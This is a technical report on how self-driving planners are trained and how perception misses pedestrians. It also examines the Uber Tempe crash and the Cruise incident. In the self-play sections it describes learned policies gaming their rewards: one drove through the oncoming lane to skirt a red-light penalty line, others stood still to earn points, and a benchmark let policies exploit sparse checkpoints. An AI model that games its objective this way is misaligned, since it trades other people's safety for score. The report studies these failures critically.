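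They also identify a less obvious gap. Recordings often show cars driving over a crosswalk at 40 kilometres per hour and pedestrians stepping off the kerb, but rarely both together, because human drivers brake. A penalty on unusual movements by the car would miss this combination, since the car's movement is ordinary. Selim and colleagues therefore measure how much rarer the whole interaction has become, and split that into how unusual the car's movement is and how unusual the other road users' movements are, given what the car does. The penalty here depends only on rarity, not on injury or vulnerability, so any protection the planner learns from it comes from how the recorded drivers behaved.

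In a 2011 paper on imitation learning, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell compared two limits on how far a cloned policy can go wrong as its errors build on one another. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert at any one step, measured in situations that the expert reached, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, the car never recovers from its first mistake and every later step goes wrong. The probability that it has gone wrong by step t is then at most εt, and adding up the steps gives

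ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

If ε instead holds in the situations the policy reaches by its own driving, the expected number of wrong steps is εT. At ten decisions a second, ten seconds of driving gives T = 100. With ε = 0.001, the first bound is then 10 wrong steps and the second is 0.1.

Both numbers are upper limits, and a real policy may do much better than 10. The larger one assumes that the car cannot recover from a mistake. The smaller one requires training in situations that the policy gets itself into, and the total harm stays that low only if the car can undo a mistake. Both count wrong steps, so clipping a kerb counts as much as clipping a pedestrian.

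Imitation can also teach a network to rely on the wrong cue, a problem called causal confusion. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated it with policies trained on recorded driving in CARLA. Some of the cars stopped, for example at a red light, and then failed to set off again. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Here the mistake mostly wastes time. But a policy that had learned to brake when the car ahead braked, rather than when someone was in the road, would seem just as competent until it encountered a pedestrian with no car ahead of it.

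### Recovering from an unfamiliar position

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to let the learner drive, ask an expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, and train it on the answers. Rowe and colleagues adapted this method, using a policy trained by reinforcement learning as the expert. They tested one network design under several kinds of training in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from recordings of real streets. The network scored 18.6 out of 100 after behaviour cloning in their own simulator, and 33.2 after practising with the expert's corrections in traffic made up of its own copies.

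In one scene, the researchers started the car near the edge of the road, where only a slow and careful turn would keep it on the tarmac. The cloned policy steered too little and drifted off, while the policy with corrected practice slowed down and returned to its lane. In another scene, the cloned policy ran into the back of a car that was slowing to a stop. The researchers picked these scenes as illustrations, so they do not show how often the failures happen. A separate test that moves the car away from its recorded position gives broader evidence that retraining helps. The retrained versions of two planners outscored the cloned ones by 45.5 to 38.4 and by 63.5 to 59.4.

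The cloned policy did beat its rival in HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a collision, scoring 32.5 to the rival's 21.6. Rowe and colleagues watched the runs and found that the cloned policy tended to drive fast enough to outrun those vehicles, while its rival gave way and often got stuck. Across all the test scenes, not just the hardest, the cloned policy collided at an average of 5.27 metres per second and its rival at 1.95. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a collision at the cloned policy's average speed involves about seven times as much energy. These averages do not show who or what the cars hit. Even so, anyone choosing between the planners by their scores in the hardest scenes would have picked the one that collided at higher speed on average.

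### Rewards added after imitation

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectionPlanner*, used imitation and then a reward to train a planner that checks its own proposals. The policy proposes a short movement, and a separate network predicts whether it will lead to a collision within a few seconds. If the network predicts a collision, the policy proposes another movement, taking the rejected ones into account. In tests on recorded Waymo scenes, the planner's collision rate was over 20 per cent lower than that of other learned planners.

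The reward is up to 1 point for a trip without a collision, depending on how far the car gets compared with the human driver, and minus 1 point for a trip with a collision. Guo and colleagues left out other terms because they complicate training, but kept progress because a car can avoid most collisions by crawling. Fewer collisions probably make everyone safer, but the penalty is again the same for hitting a person as for hitting a bollard. The collision predictor doesn't distinguish between them either, since it outputs only yes or no.

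Training directly on a benchmark's score brings other problems. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two in a benchmark that compares a planned path with up to three paths rated by people. The benchmark checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a policy could wander in between, over 26 metres of road at 13 metres per second, without losing points. It also uses whichever rated path gives the best score, so a policy could learn to aim for the easiest. To prevent these exploits, the researchers changed the training reward to check every second and combine all the rated paths. Their work is therefore evidence of a weakness in the score, but it doesn't show that a car exploited it.

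A simulated driver can also raise its score by barely moving. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early model did well on a measure of speed control because 76 per cent of the road users it controlled had practically stopped. The researchers discovered this only by checking how far the road users moved. Their final model kept 95 per cent of the recorded speed. *CaRL* (2025) reports a similar problem with policies trained on an older reward that included many hints about good driving. These policies sometimes learned to wait at green lights. In one training run, the policy stayed still on many routes because a stationary car kept earning points for its position and direction. Defenders of lenient collision penalties are therefore right that an inexperienced policy can learn to stand still, but such hints can cause this even without a large penalty for crashing.

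### Drivers trained among their own copies

In self-play, one policy controls every car in the simulator, so the traffic changes as the policy learns. Self-play produces far more near-collisions than recordings of human driving contain. The best-known example, Gigaflow, covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training, and its developers reported more than 3 million kilometres between incidents.

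In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce that success on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they eventually hope to use the policy. Their simulator marks a red light with a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses points for crossing it. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so some cars learned to use that lane to drive around the line and enter the junction on red without losing any points.

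This is the clearest case in these trials of a policy protecting its reward by putting other people in danger, because someone driving out of the junction would meet the car head-on. Sisask and colleagues attributed only about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they examined in CARLA to this trick. The rest happened when a light changed after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA counts as a violation and the training simulator does not.

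The researchers also tested the same policy in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car at a give-way line on a side road, with the policy driving both. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the encounters. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the policy evidently wasn't using the lines to determine which car went first. That works as long as both cars run the same software, but a person driving on the main road expects the other car to wait.

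The policy had no reward for how it treated pedestrians at crosswalks. When a pedestrian stood waiting, the car stopped in 39 per cent of 64 trials. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car stopped in 14 per cent, drove across in front of them in 15 per cent, and passed behind them in 71 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which brings the yielding total to 85 per cent. That seems generous, because these pedestrians follow a fixed path, while a real person might hesitate or step back into the car's way.

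Good results among copies can also disappear when the other drivers change. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies for 100 billion steps and then tested them with different drivers. A policy caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but roughly ten times as many among cars that followed the IDM formula, and longer training did not steadily reduce that second number. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap. More generally, a policy trained only to maximise reward can drift away from human habits and fail to coordinate safely with people (*SPACeR*, 2025).

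Distelzweig and colleagues also show how a total score can hide a trade-off. On interPlan, a benchmark of difficult scenes, their self-play policy scored 42.1 and a rule-based planner scored 41.7. The self-play policy came dangerously close to other road users more often, scoring 65 for time to collision against the planner's 90, but it made up for this by scoring 70 for progress against the planner's 45.

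A small amount of human driving data can reduce the collisions that simulated drivers cause. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies that practised on 100 maps caused a collision in 28.9 per cent of tests with IDM traffic. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving cut this to 16.8 per cent, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8 per cent. More varied practice helped most, and a policy that practised on 50,000 maps with no human driving data caused a collision in 3.8 per cent of tests. That policy was involved in a collision in 7.6 per cent of tests, so a score that counted only the collisions it caused would leave out half of them.

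Giving a car more cautious weights does not always make it safer. Distelzweig and colleagues tested aggressive, normal and cautious settings of one policy. The aggressive setting had the most collisions, but the cautious one had slightly more than the normal one, possibly because hesitating in dense traffic provokes other drivers into mistakes. In the Tartu simulator, where each car had its own randomly chosen collision weight, 49 per cent of collisions involved a car with a weight in the lowest tenth of the range. The other car's weight made little difference, so a high collision weight gave a car little protection from another car with a low one.

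### What happens after a simulated collision

The simulators treat a collision as an event in the training of one car. They differ in what they do with that car afterwards, and none of the three in the table simulates what happens to the people involved.

| Trial | Collisions and departures that cost points | After a collision | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sisask and colleagues | Hitting a vehicle or the road border, at the same rate | The run ends for cars with a high collision weight; others drive on | Follow fixed paths |
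| Rowe and colleagues | Hitting a vehicle; leaving the road | The offending car stops where it is | Repeat recorded movements |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, simple reward | Any collision; leaving the road | The simulator removes the car | Repeat recorded movements |

When a simulator removes a crashed car, it clears the road for the cars behind. On a real street, the wreck may block a lane, and an injured cyclist may be lying in that lane. Rowe and colleagues' simulation is closer to this because other cars have to get round the stopped car, but a policy still gets no practice in keeping away from an injured person.

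None of the three rewards gives a pedestrian a separate value. The vehicles in the Tartu simulator range from a bicycle to a bus, and a car loses the same number of points for hitting either at a given speed. Like Cai and colleagues, Sisask and colleagues and Rowe and colleagues increase the penalty with speed. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a simpler test, in which every car must reach its goal, stay on the road and avoid hitting the others. Injury is also missing from the most common measures in around 100 papers that used CARLA, which *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists as success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score.

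Simulated pedestrians who cannot react make some driving look more dangerous than it is and some look safer. They never jump out of the way, so some simulated collisions would not happen on a real street. They also never stumble, turn back or freeze, so a policy can learn to pass just behind them and seem safe.

None of these experiments tested the software of a commercial robotaxi. The Tartu networks have about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's, and Sisask and colleagues consider the networks' collision rates too high for real roads. The networks also received the exact position of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, which a real car has to estimate from sensors that sometimes miss people or misplace them.

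## Whom perception misses, and how that changes the choice

However heavily an objective weighs a cyclist's injuries, the weight has no effect on a close pass if perception fails to report the cyclist.

### How faint a detection is worth braking for

A detector seldom gives a plain yes or no. It may report a 5 per cent chance that something is in the road, and the planner must then brake or carry on. Let p be that probability, C_miss the cost of carrying on when something is there, and C_false the cost of braking when nothing is. If braking always prevents the collision, the car should brake when

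p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

The two sides are equal at the threshold

p* = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose the objective assigns a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 1,000 to missing a person and 10 to missing debris. The braking threshold is then a probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.001, for a person and 1/11, or about 0.09, for debris. If a detection with 5 per cent confidence is labelled "person", the expected penalty is 50 for carrying on and 0.95 for braking, so the car brakes. If the label is "debris" but the shape, position and confidence are the same, the expected penalty for carrying on is only 0.5, so the car drives on.

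These weights are defensible, since few people want a car to brake as readily for a cardboard box as for a child. But they make a wrong label very dangerous. Labels do go wrong on the road. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software's label for the pedestrian kept changing. The values assigned to labels can also be wrong, as when Waymo's software gave a pole a low damage score.

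A higher penalty for false alarms also raises the threshold. If passengers complain about sudden braking and the developers raise C_false from 1 to 10, the threshold for a person rises to 10/1,010, or about 0.01. The car then no longer brakes for people it detects with a confidence between 0.1 and 1 per cent. This gives passengers a smoother ride but puts pedestrians at greater risk.

Passengers notice every false alarm, but a miss "leaves no trace at run time" (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*). Developers who tune a car by the complaints they receive will therefore tend to raise the threshold. Safety can also be a reason to raise it, because needless braking can injure someone in the vehicle behind. C_false should include that harm as an estimate of injuries, not as a count of annoyed passengers.

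### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

Researchers audit a detector by running it on street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian, then counting the pedestrians it misses. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that the detectors of the time did clearly worse on children. Li, Sarro and colleagues published a larger audit in 2023, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, which they later revised and renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

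The team ran eight research detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets, after two annotators labelled the pedestrians by apparent age and gender. They kept only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so these were the easier cases. In the revised version of the paper, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children on average and 23.8 per cent of adults. All eight did worse on children, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 pairings of a detector with a dataset.

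| Average share missed | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The more accurate detectors had a larger relative gap between children and adults. Cascade R-CNN, one of the two best, missed 5.1 per cent of adults and 26.6 per cent of children, a rate about five times as high. PRNet, the worst, missed 44.7 per cent of adults and 61.3 per cent of children. The night figure for children is the least reliable in the table, because its percentages are consistent with a sample of only 71 children.

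Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often because children take up less of the image. Their evidence is that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small outlines. But a shortage of children in the training images could also explain the misses. The remedy depends on the cause, since a sharper camera would help with small outlines and more pictures of children would help with a shortage.

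Li and colleagues' result for skin tone changed between the two versions of their paper. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) had already raised the question of whether detection varies with skin tone, grouping pedestrians by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to predict how easily skin burns. In their first version, Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians more often, by 7.5 percentage points, and put the finding in the title. The revised version lists the same eight detectors and the same 3,513 skin-tone labels, but reports that lighter-skinned pedestrians were missed more often, by an average of 0.4 points, which was not significant. The three detectors with significant gaps all missed lighter-skinned people more often.

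New data cannot explain the reversal, so the first figure should carry little weight. The second doesn't prove equal treatment either, since it rests on 789 darker-skinned pedestrians from a single dataset. The finding for gender is firmer in one respect, because all eight detectors missed more women than men at night, and the difference was significant for six of them. There was no real difference by day.

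### Posture and mobility aids

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) audited eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using marked joint positions to sort people by posture. Three of the eight were versions of YOLOv12, a fast general-purpose detector released that year. When detections with a confidence below 0.25 were ignored, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of people on average. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight, closely placed legs than for people in mid-stride. For people in side view, it was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away.

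A person with legs together is usually standing still, perhaps waiting to cross, and a person in side view is often already crossing. Size does not account for these gaps, because they kept the same direction when Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked only at people more than 110 pixels tall. Hiding the lower body raised the miss rate more than any posture did. Covering an ankle, knee or hip raised it by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 for an eye, ear or nose. A parked car hides the legs of pedestrians who step out from behind it.

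The audit also shows what happens when engineers raise the minimum confidence to get rid of false alarms. These are the figures for the largest YOLOv12 model tested:

| Minimum confidence | All pedestrians missed | Extra misses for people with legs together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 4.6 points |
| 0.25 | 18.9% | 12.1 points |
| 0.50 | 27.5% | 14.8 points |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 15.7 points |

Raising the setting from 0.25 to 0.50 reduces false detections of pedestrians, but the system then misses nearly 50% more real pedestrians. People standing still make up a disproportionate share of those additional misses.

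It is harder to audit how well detectors find wheelchair users, because the standard driving datasets label them as pedestrians, if at all. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, and trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of people. The best detector, YOLOX, reached a mean average precision of 49.5 per cent, a score that combines finding people, avoiding false alarms and drawing an accurate box. It scored 49.0 on people who appeared large in the image and 14.8 on those who appeared small.

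A detector's score also falls when it finds someone in a wheelchair but assigns the wrong category, so the 49.5 does not mean that half the wheelchair users went undetected. That mistake would not affect a car that brakes for all nine categories. The volunteers were graduate students, none of whom used a mobility aid in daily life, and the camera stood on a 4-metre pole, so it is still unclear how well a car's own cameras would detect real wheelchair users in traffic. None of the three teams labelled people lying in the road, who may be unable to move out of the way.

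### When the confidence score is wrong

The braking threshold works only if a reported probability of 5 per cent is accurate. Engineers call a detector calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of its detections at a confidence of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that calibration often breaks down under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in the training data, and that the calibration error can vary with an object's class, size and position in the image.

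A network learns its scores from the training images, so a score reflects how often similar-looking shapes in those images were people. Suppose that most of the images show daylight, and that 2 in 100 of the vague grey shapes in them are people. The network learns to score such shapes 0.02. At night, people in dark coats look like vague grey shapes too, so perhaps 15 in 100 of these shapes are people, but the network still scores them 0.02.

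Taylor and colleagues found a real case of this. They used ordinary driving images to fit a program that turns a detector's outputs into probabilities, and on new images of the same kind it was accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point. But in photographs of fog, 17 per cent of the detections it rated at about 9 per cent were real objects. The team checked detections near 9 per cent because that is the threshold for braking when a missed object is valued at 10. At 17 per cent, the expected loss is 1.7 from driving on and 0.83 from braking, so a car using the program's probabilities would drive on when it should brake.

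The usual summary of such errors is the expected calibration error. It sorts detections into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that were correct, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |correct_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, and N is the total. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that this error was 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night for a detector called DETR. DETR's confidence was therefore unreliable even in clear weather.

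Developers can correct a detector's scores after training, for instance by rescaling them to match its results on a set of labelled images. But a correction fitted to daytime images may not fix the detector's errors at night. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which studies 3D object detectors, says that such corrections fail when conditions change, and reports better results from a correction that accounts for how closely each new input resembles the training data. Without labelled images from the new conditions, developers also have to estimate the detector's accuracy there, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that existing methods overestimate it.

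The threshold for a person is especially hard to check because it is so low. To confirm that a confidence of 0.001 means a one-in-a-thousand chance of a person, a developer needs many thousands of detections at about that score, with separate sets for night, rain and fog. An error that looks trivial on a chart can determine whether the car brakes. If the detector's score is 0.0005 when the true chance is 0.01, the car drives on at an expected loss of 10 to avoid a false alarm with a loss of 1.

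### From a photograph to a whole car

An audit scores single photographs, but a car gets many frames of the same person. Its tracking program carries an object forward from frame to frame, so one miss usually does no harm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

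We can apply the nine-miss rule to the average miss rates in the audit by Li and colleagues if we assume that misses in different frames are independent. The chance of nine misses in a row is then about 600 in a million for a child (0.439⁹) and about 2.4 in a million for an adult (0.238⁹). Tracking makes both risks small, but the child's risk is about 250 times the adult's, compared with less than twice the adult's in single photographs.

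Real frames are not independent, though. A child who is too small or too dark to detect in one frame is nearly as small and dark in the next, so long runs of misses are far more common than this calculation implies. Converting an audit's miss rate into a crash rate therefore requires knowing how misses cluster across frames.

Track tests avoid the problem by measuring what the complete car does. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes one such test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. The institute drove three 2023 models at 25 miles per hour in the dark towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the track, and measured how much automatic braking slowed them. In some runs the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, arranged like those on road workers' clothing.

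| Average cut in speed, low beams | Black clothing, unlit | Black clothing, lit crosswalk | Reflective strips, unlit | Reflective strips, lit crosswalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 0% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 30% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lit crosswalk had 20 lux of added light, the level American federal guidance recommends. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow for the strips at any light level, although strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a person. The Forester hit the dummy in only one run of the test.

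AAA's *Pedestrian detection technologies show improvement at nighttime* (2025) reports night tests of 2024 and 2025 models that replicated the motoring association's 2019 tests. The cars avoided the pedestrian dummy in 60 per cent of the night runs, up from none in 2019. High-visibility clothing did not worsen the results by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

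All these cars have a human driver, and their braking systems are much simpler than a robotaxi's perception system. But the tests show that a complete vehicle, with its tracking and brakes working, can fail to react to people in high-visibility clothing. The tests don't show why, because IIHS measured the cars' speed and not what their software computed. A car that failed to slow may have missed the dummy altogether or detected it with a confidence below its braking threshold.

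### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to lower the minimum confidence for reporting an object when conditions are bad. Taylor and colleagues tested this on an unmodified detector, aiming to miss at most 20 per cent of objects. A setting that met this aim on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent at night. Separate settings for night reduced this to 20 per cent, but left between 43 and 117 false detections in every image. A tracker would discard many of these and others would lie off the road, so the car would not brake for each one. Even so, when the team scored misses and false detections together, with a fixed relative weight, separate settings for each type of weather did no better than a single setting. No setting could recover between 11 and 18 per cent of objects, because the detector never produced a usable box for them.

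Their own proposal lets the user set how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, then applies the threshold derived above to each detection. This makes the ratio explicit, which most published objectives do not. But the same ratio applies to every class, so a missed pedestrian counts the same as a missed van. The team has not yet run its full evaluation.

A planner can also allow for doubt about the label. Suppose that the 5 per cent detection from earlier is made up of a 4.5 per cent chance of debris and a 0.5 per cent chance of a person. A planner that keeps only the likelier label puts the cost of driving on at 0.5 and does not brake. One that adds up both possibilities gets

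0.045 × 10 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 5.45

against 0.95 for braking, and stops. This protects people whom perception mislabels, provided that the small probabilities are right, and they are the hardest ones to calibrate. The cost is that the car now brakes for a good deal of real debris.

Other researchers add a monitor that warns when perception may be failing. Many monitors look for unfamiliar images, but Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, argue that an unfamiliar image is not the same as a failing detector. The people standing still whom the detectors missed, for example, were in ordinary street scenes. Their monitor compares the detector's internal representation of an image with that of a second, general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm when the two diverge. The second network takes computing time, and the car still has to slow down when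 the alarm sounds, so an oversensitive monitor brings back the problem of false alarms.

A monitor also needs some independence from the detector it watches, because a program that relies on a detector can fail along with it. *When Every Millisecond Counts* (2025) reports such a failure in a program that looks for dangerous events in traffic, such as a cyclist suddenly changing lanes. The program failed when blurred images and small objects caused the object detector that supplied its input to fail.

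More sensors can supply that independence. The audits above all used camera images, whereas lidar provides its own light and works in the dark. Suppose that at night a camera misses 20 per cent of pedestrians and a lidar misses 10 per cent. If their failures are unrelated and the car brakes when either sensor detects someone, it misses 2 per cent. If it brakes only when both do, it misses 28 per cent. However, the first rule also makes the car brake for either sensor's false alarms, most of which the second rule avoids. The choice of rule therefore shifts risk between passengers and pedestrians, just as a weight in the objective does. In heavy snow both sensors may fail together, which reduces the benefit of having two.

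Better lighting is cheaper. In the track tests, on an unlit road with the dummy in black, switching from low to high beams raised the Honda's average speed reduction from 0 to 40 per cent and the Mazda's from 30 to 68 per cent. But high beams dazzle oncoming drivers, and more light did not always help, as the Mazda slowed slightly less for a dummy in white under added lighting than without it.

The last remedy is to brake for anything solid in the path, whatever its label. If every object has the value of a person, the threshold is 0.001 for all of them and a wrong label doesn't affect it, but the car will brake for cardboard boxes and the traffic behind will have to react. A compromise is to set a minimum value of, say, 100, which a label can raise but never lower. The threshold for debris is then about 0.01, and the 5 per cent detection triggers braking under either label.

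Ignoring object labels works when a planner is deciding whether to brake and the alternative is an empty road, but it fails when there is someone on each side. A planner that gives every object equal weight would choose between the lorry and the cyclist by counting collisions, and would drive closer to the cyclist.

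## What crash investigations found

After a serious collision, investigators can often get the car's logs, which were not available in the track tests. The logs record how the perception system labelled the person, where the software expected them to go and when the car braked. Investigators have examined three collisions with pedestrians in this way. They involved an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023, and a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, in 2026.

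### Tempe, from detection to impact

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, 380 feet (116 metres) from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its own driving software approached at about 45 miles per hour (mph), with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates accidents without assigning blame. The sequence below comes from its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

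| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
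| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, but Uber's software failed to forecast correctly where she would go. It based each forecast on the object's recent positions and on a goal that depended on its label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An unknown object was given no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's recent positions and made its next forecast as if the object had just appeared.

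A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres per second covers about 3.6 metres in the time between the table's 5.2-second and 2.6-second entries. That is most of the width of a lane, and enough to show that something is crossing the road, however the software classifies it. But the software kept deleting the positions that would have shown this.

Uber's software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. The software did not explicitly assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a crosswalk. It could forecast a crossing from their speed, but only while it continuously detected them and labelled them pedestrians. Uber's staff knew that people cross away from crosswalks. The company trained its operators on a closed course to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely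 encountered them. This was a specification failure in the planner's inputs, because the forecasts left out a common way that people enter the road.

### The rules on hard braking

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as needing to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or with a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed, to avoid a collision. Jerk is how quickly the braking force builds up, and passengers feel high jerk as a jolt.

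The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the delay.

When the second was up, the car would brake as hard as the two limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The software sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

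Like a flat collision penalty, this rule gives no credit for hitting someone at 20 mph instead of 40.

The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of each limit's separate effect. The estimate assumes that the car was 22 metres from the woman, travelling at 43 mph and already slowing gently for a planned turn, and that the brakes responded immediately.

| Braking from the start of the emergency | Speed at impact |
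|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | about 31 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | about 22 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | about 17 mph |

To get from the first row to the second, Uber would have had to drop both the one-second delay and the rule against braking only to soften a collision. Raising the jerk limit to 20, as Uber did after the crash, would have removed about another 9 mph. A slower car would also have reached her later, giving her more time to walk clear, but the estimate leaves this out.

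The delay and the limits did benefit passengers and following traffic, by reducing sudden stops. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of these rear-end collisions, but they show that the risk was real. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's early findings, says Uber aimed to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

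The deleted positions and the missing goal for jaywalkers were errors that benefited nobody, and Uber could correct them without making anyone less safe or comfortable. The braking rules, however, involved a trade-off, in which Uber accepted more danger to people in front of the car in return for fewer false alarms.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving. The two companies said the radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

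After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. They also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to soften a collision. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the pedestrian. That result supports the NTSB's account of the mechanism, but Uber changed so much at once that it is hard to tell how much each fix contributed.

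Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A slower car has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake hard, so the result doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph.

### The person in the driver's seat

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone was distracting her. Her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

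An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its severity. In a test at the site four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see, from 637 feet (194 metres) away, a colleague dressed like the pedestrian. The NTSB also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the driver's seat.

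A more attentive operator would have kept the software faults from showing, but the faults would have remained, and a driverless taxi has no operator to compensate for them. The braking rules also relied on the operator to deal with an emergency, yet the software didn't alert her when the one-second delay began. When the alert sounded, she had a fifth of a second left before impact. She failed to supervise the car because she was distracted, but the system was also designed in a way that left her to notice the emergency unaided.

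The NTSB listed other contributing factors, including Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced. The NTSB determines probable cause to help prevent similar accidents, and it did not rank the software's faults by how much harm each did.

### San Francisco, after the first impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and left the scene. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was 80 per cent owned by General Motors (GM). Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes.

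Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the collision, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the other vehicle was one car length ahead in the next lane, and that Exponent judged the accident impossible to predict. The Cruise car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it reached her. It hit her at 18.6 mph, Smart Cities Dive reports, and ran over her with its left wheel.

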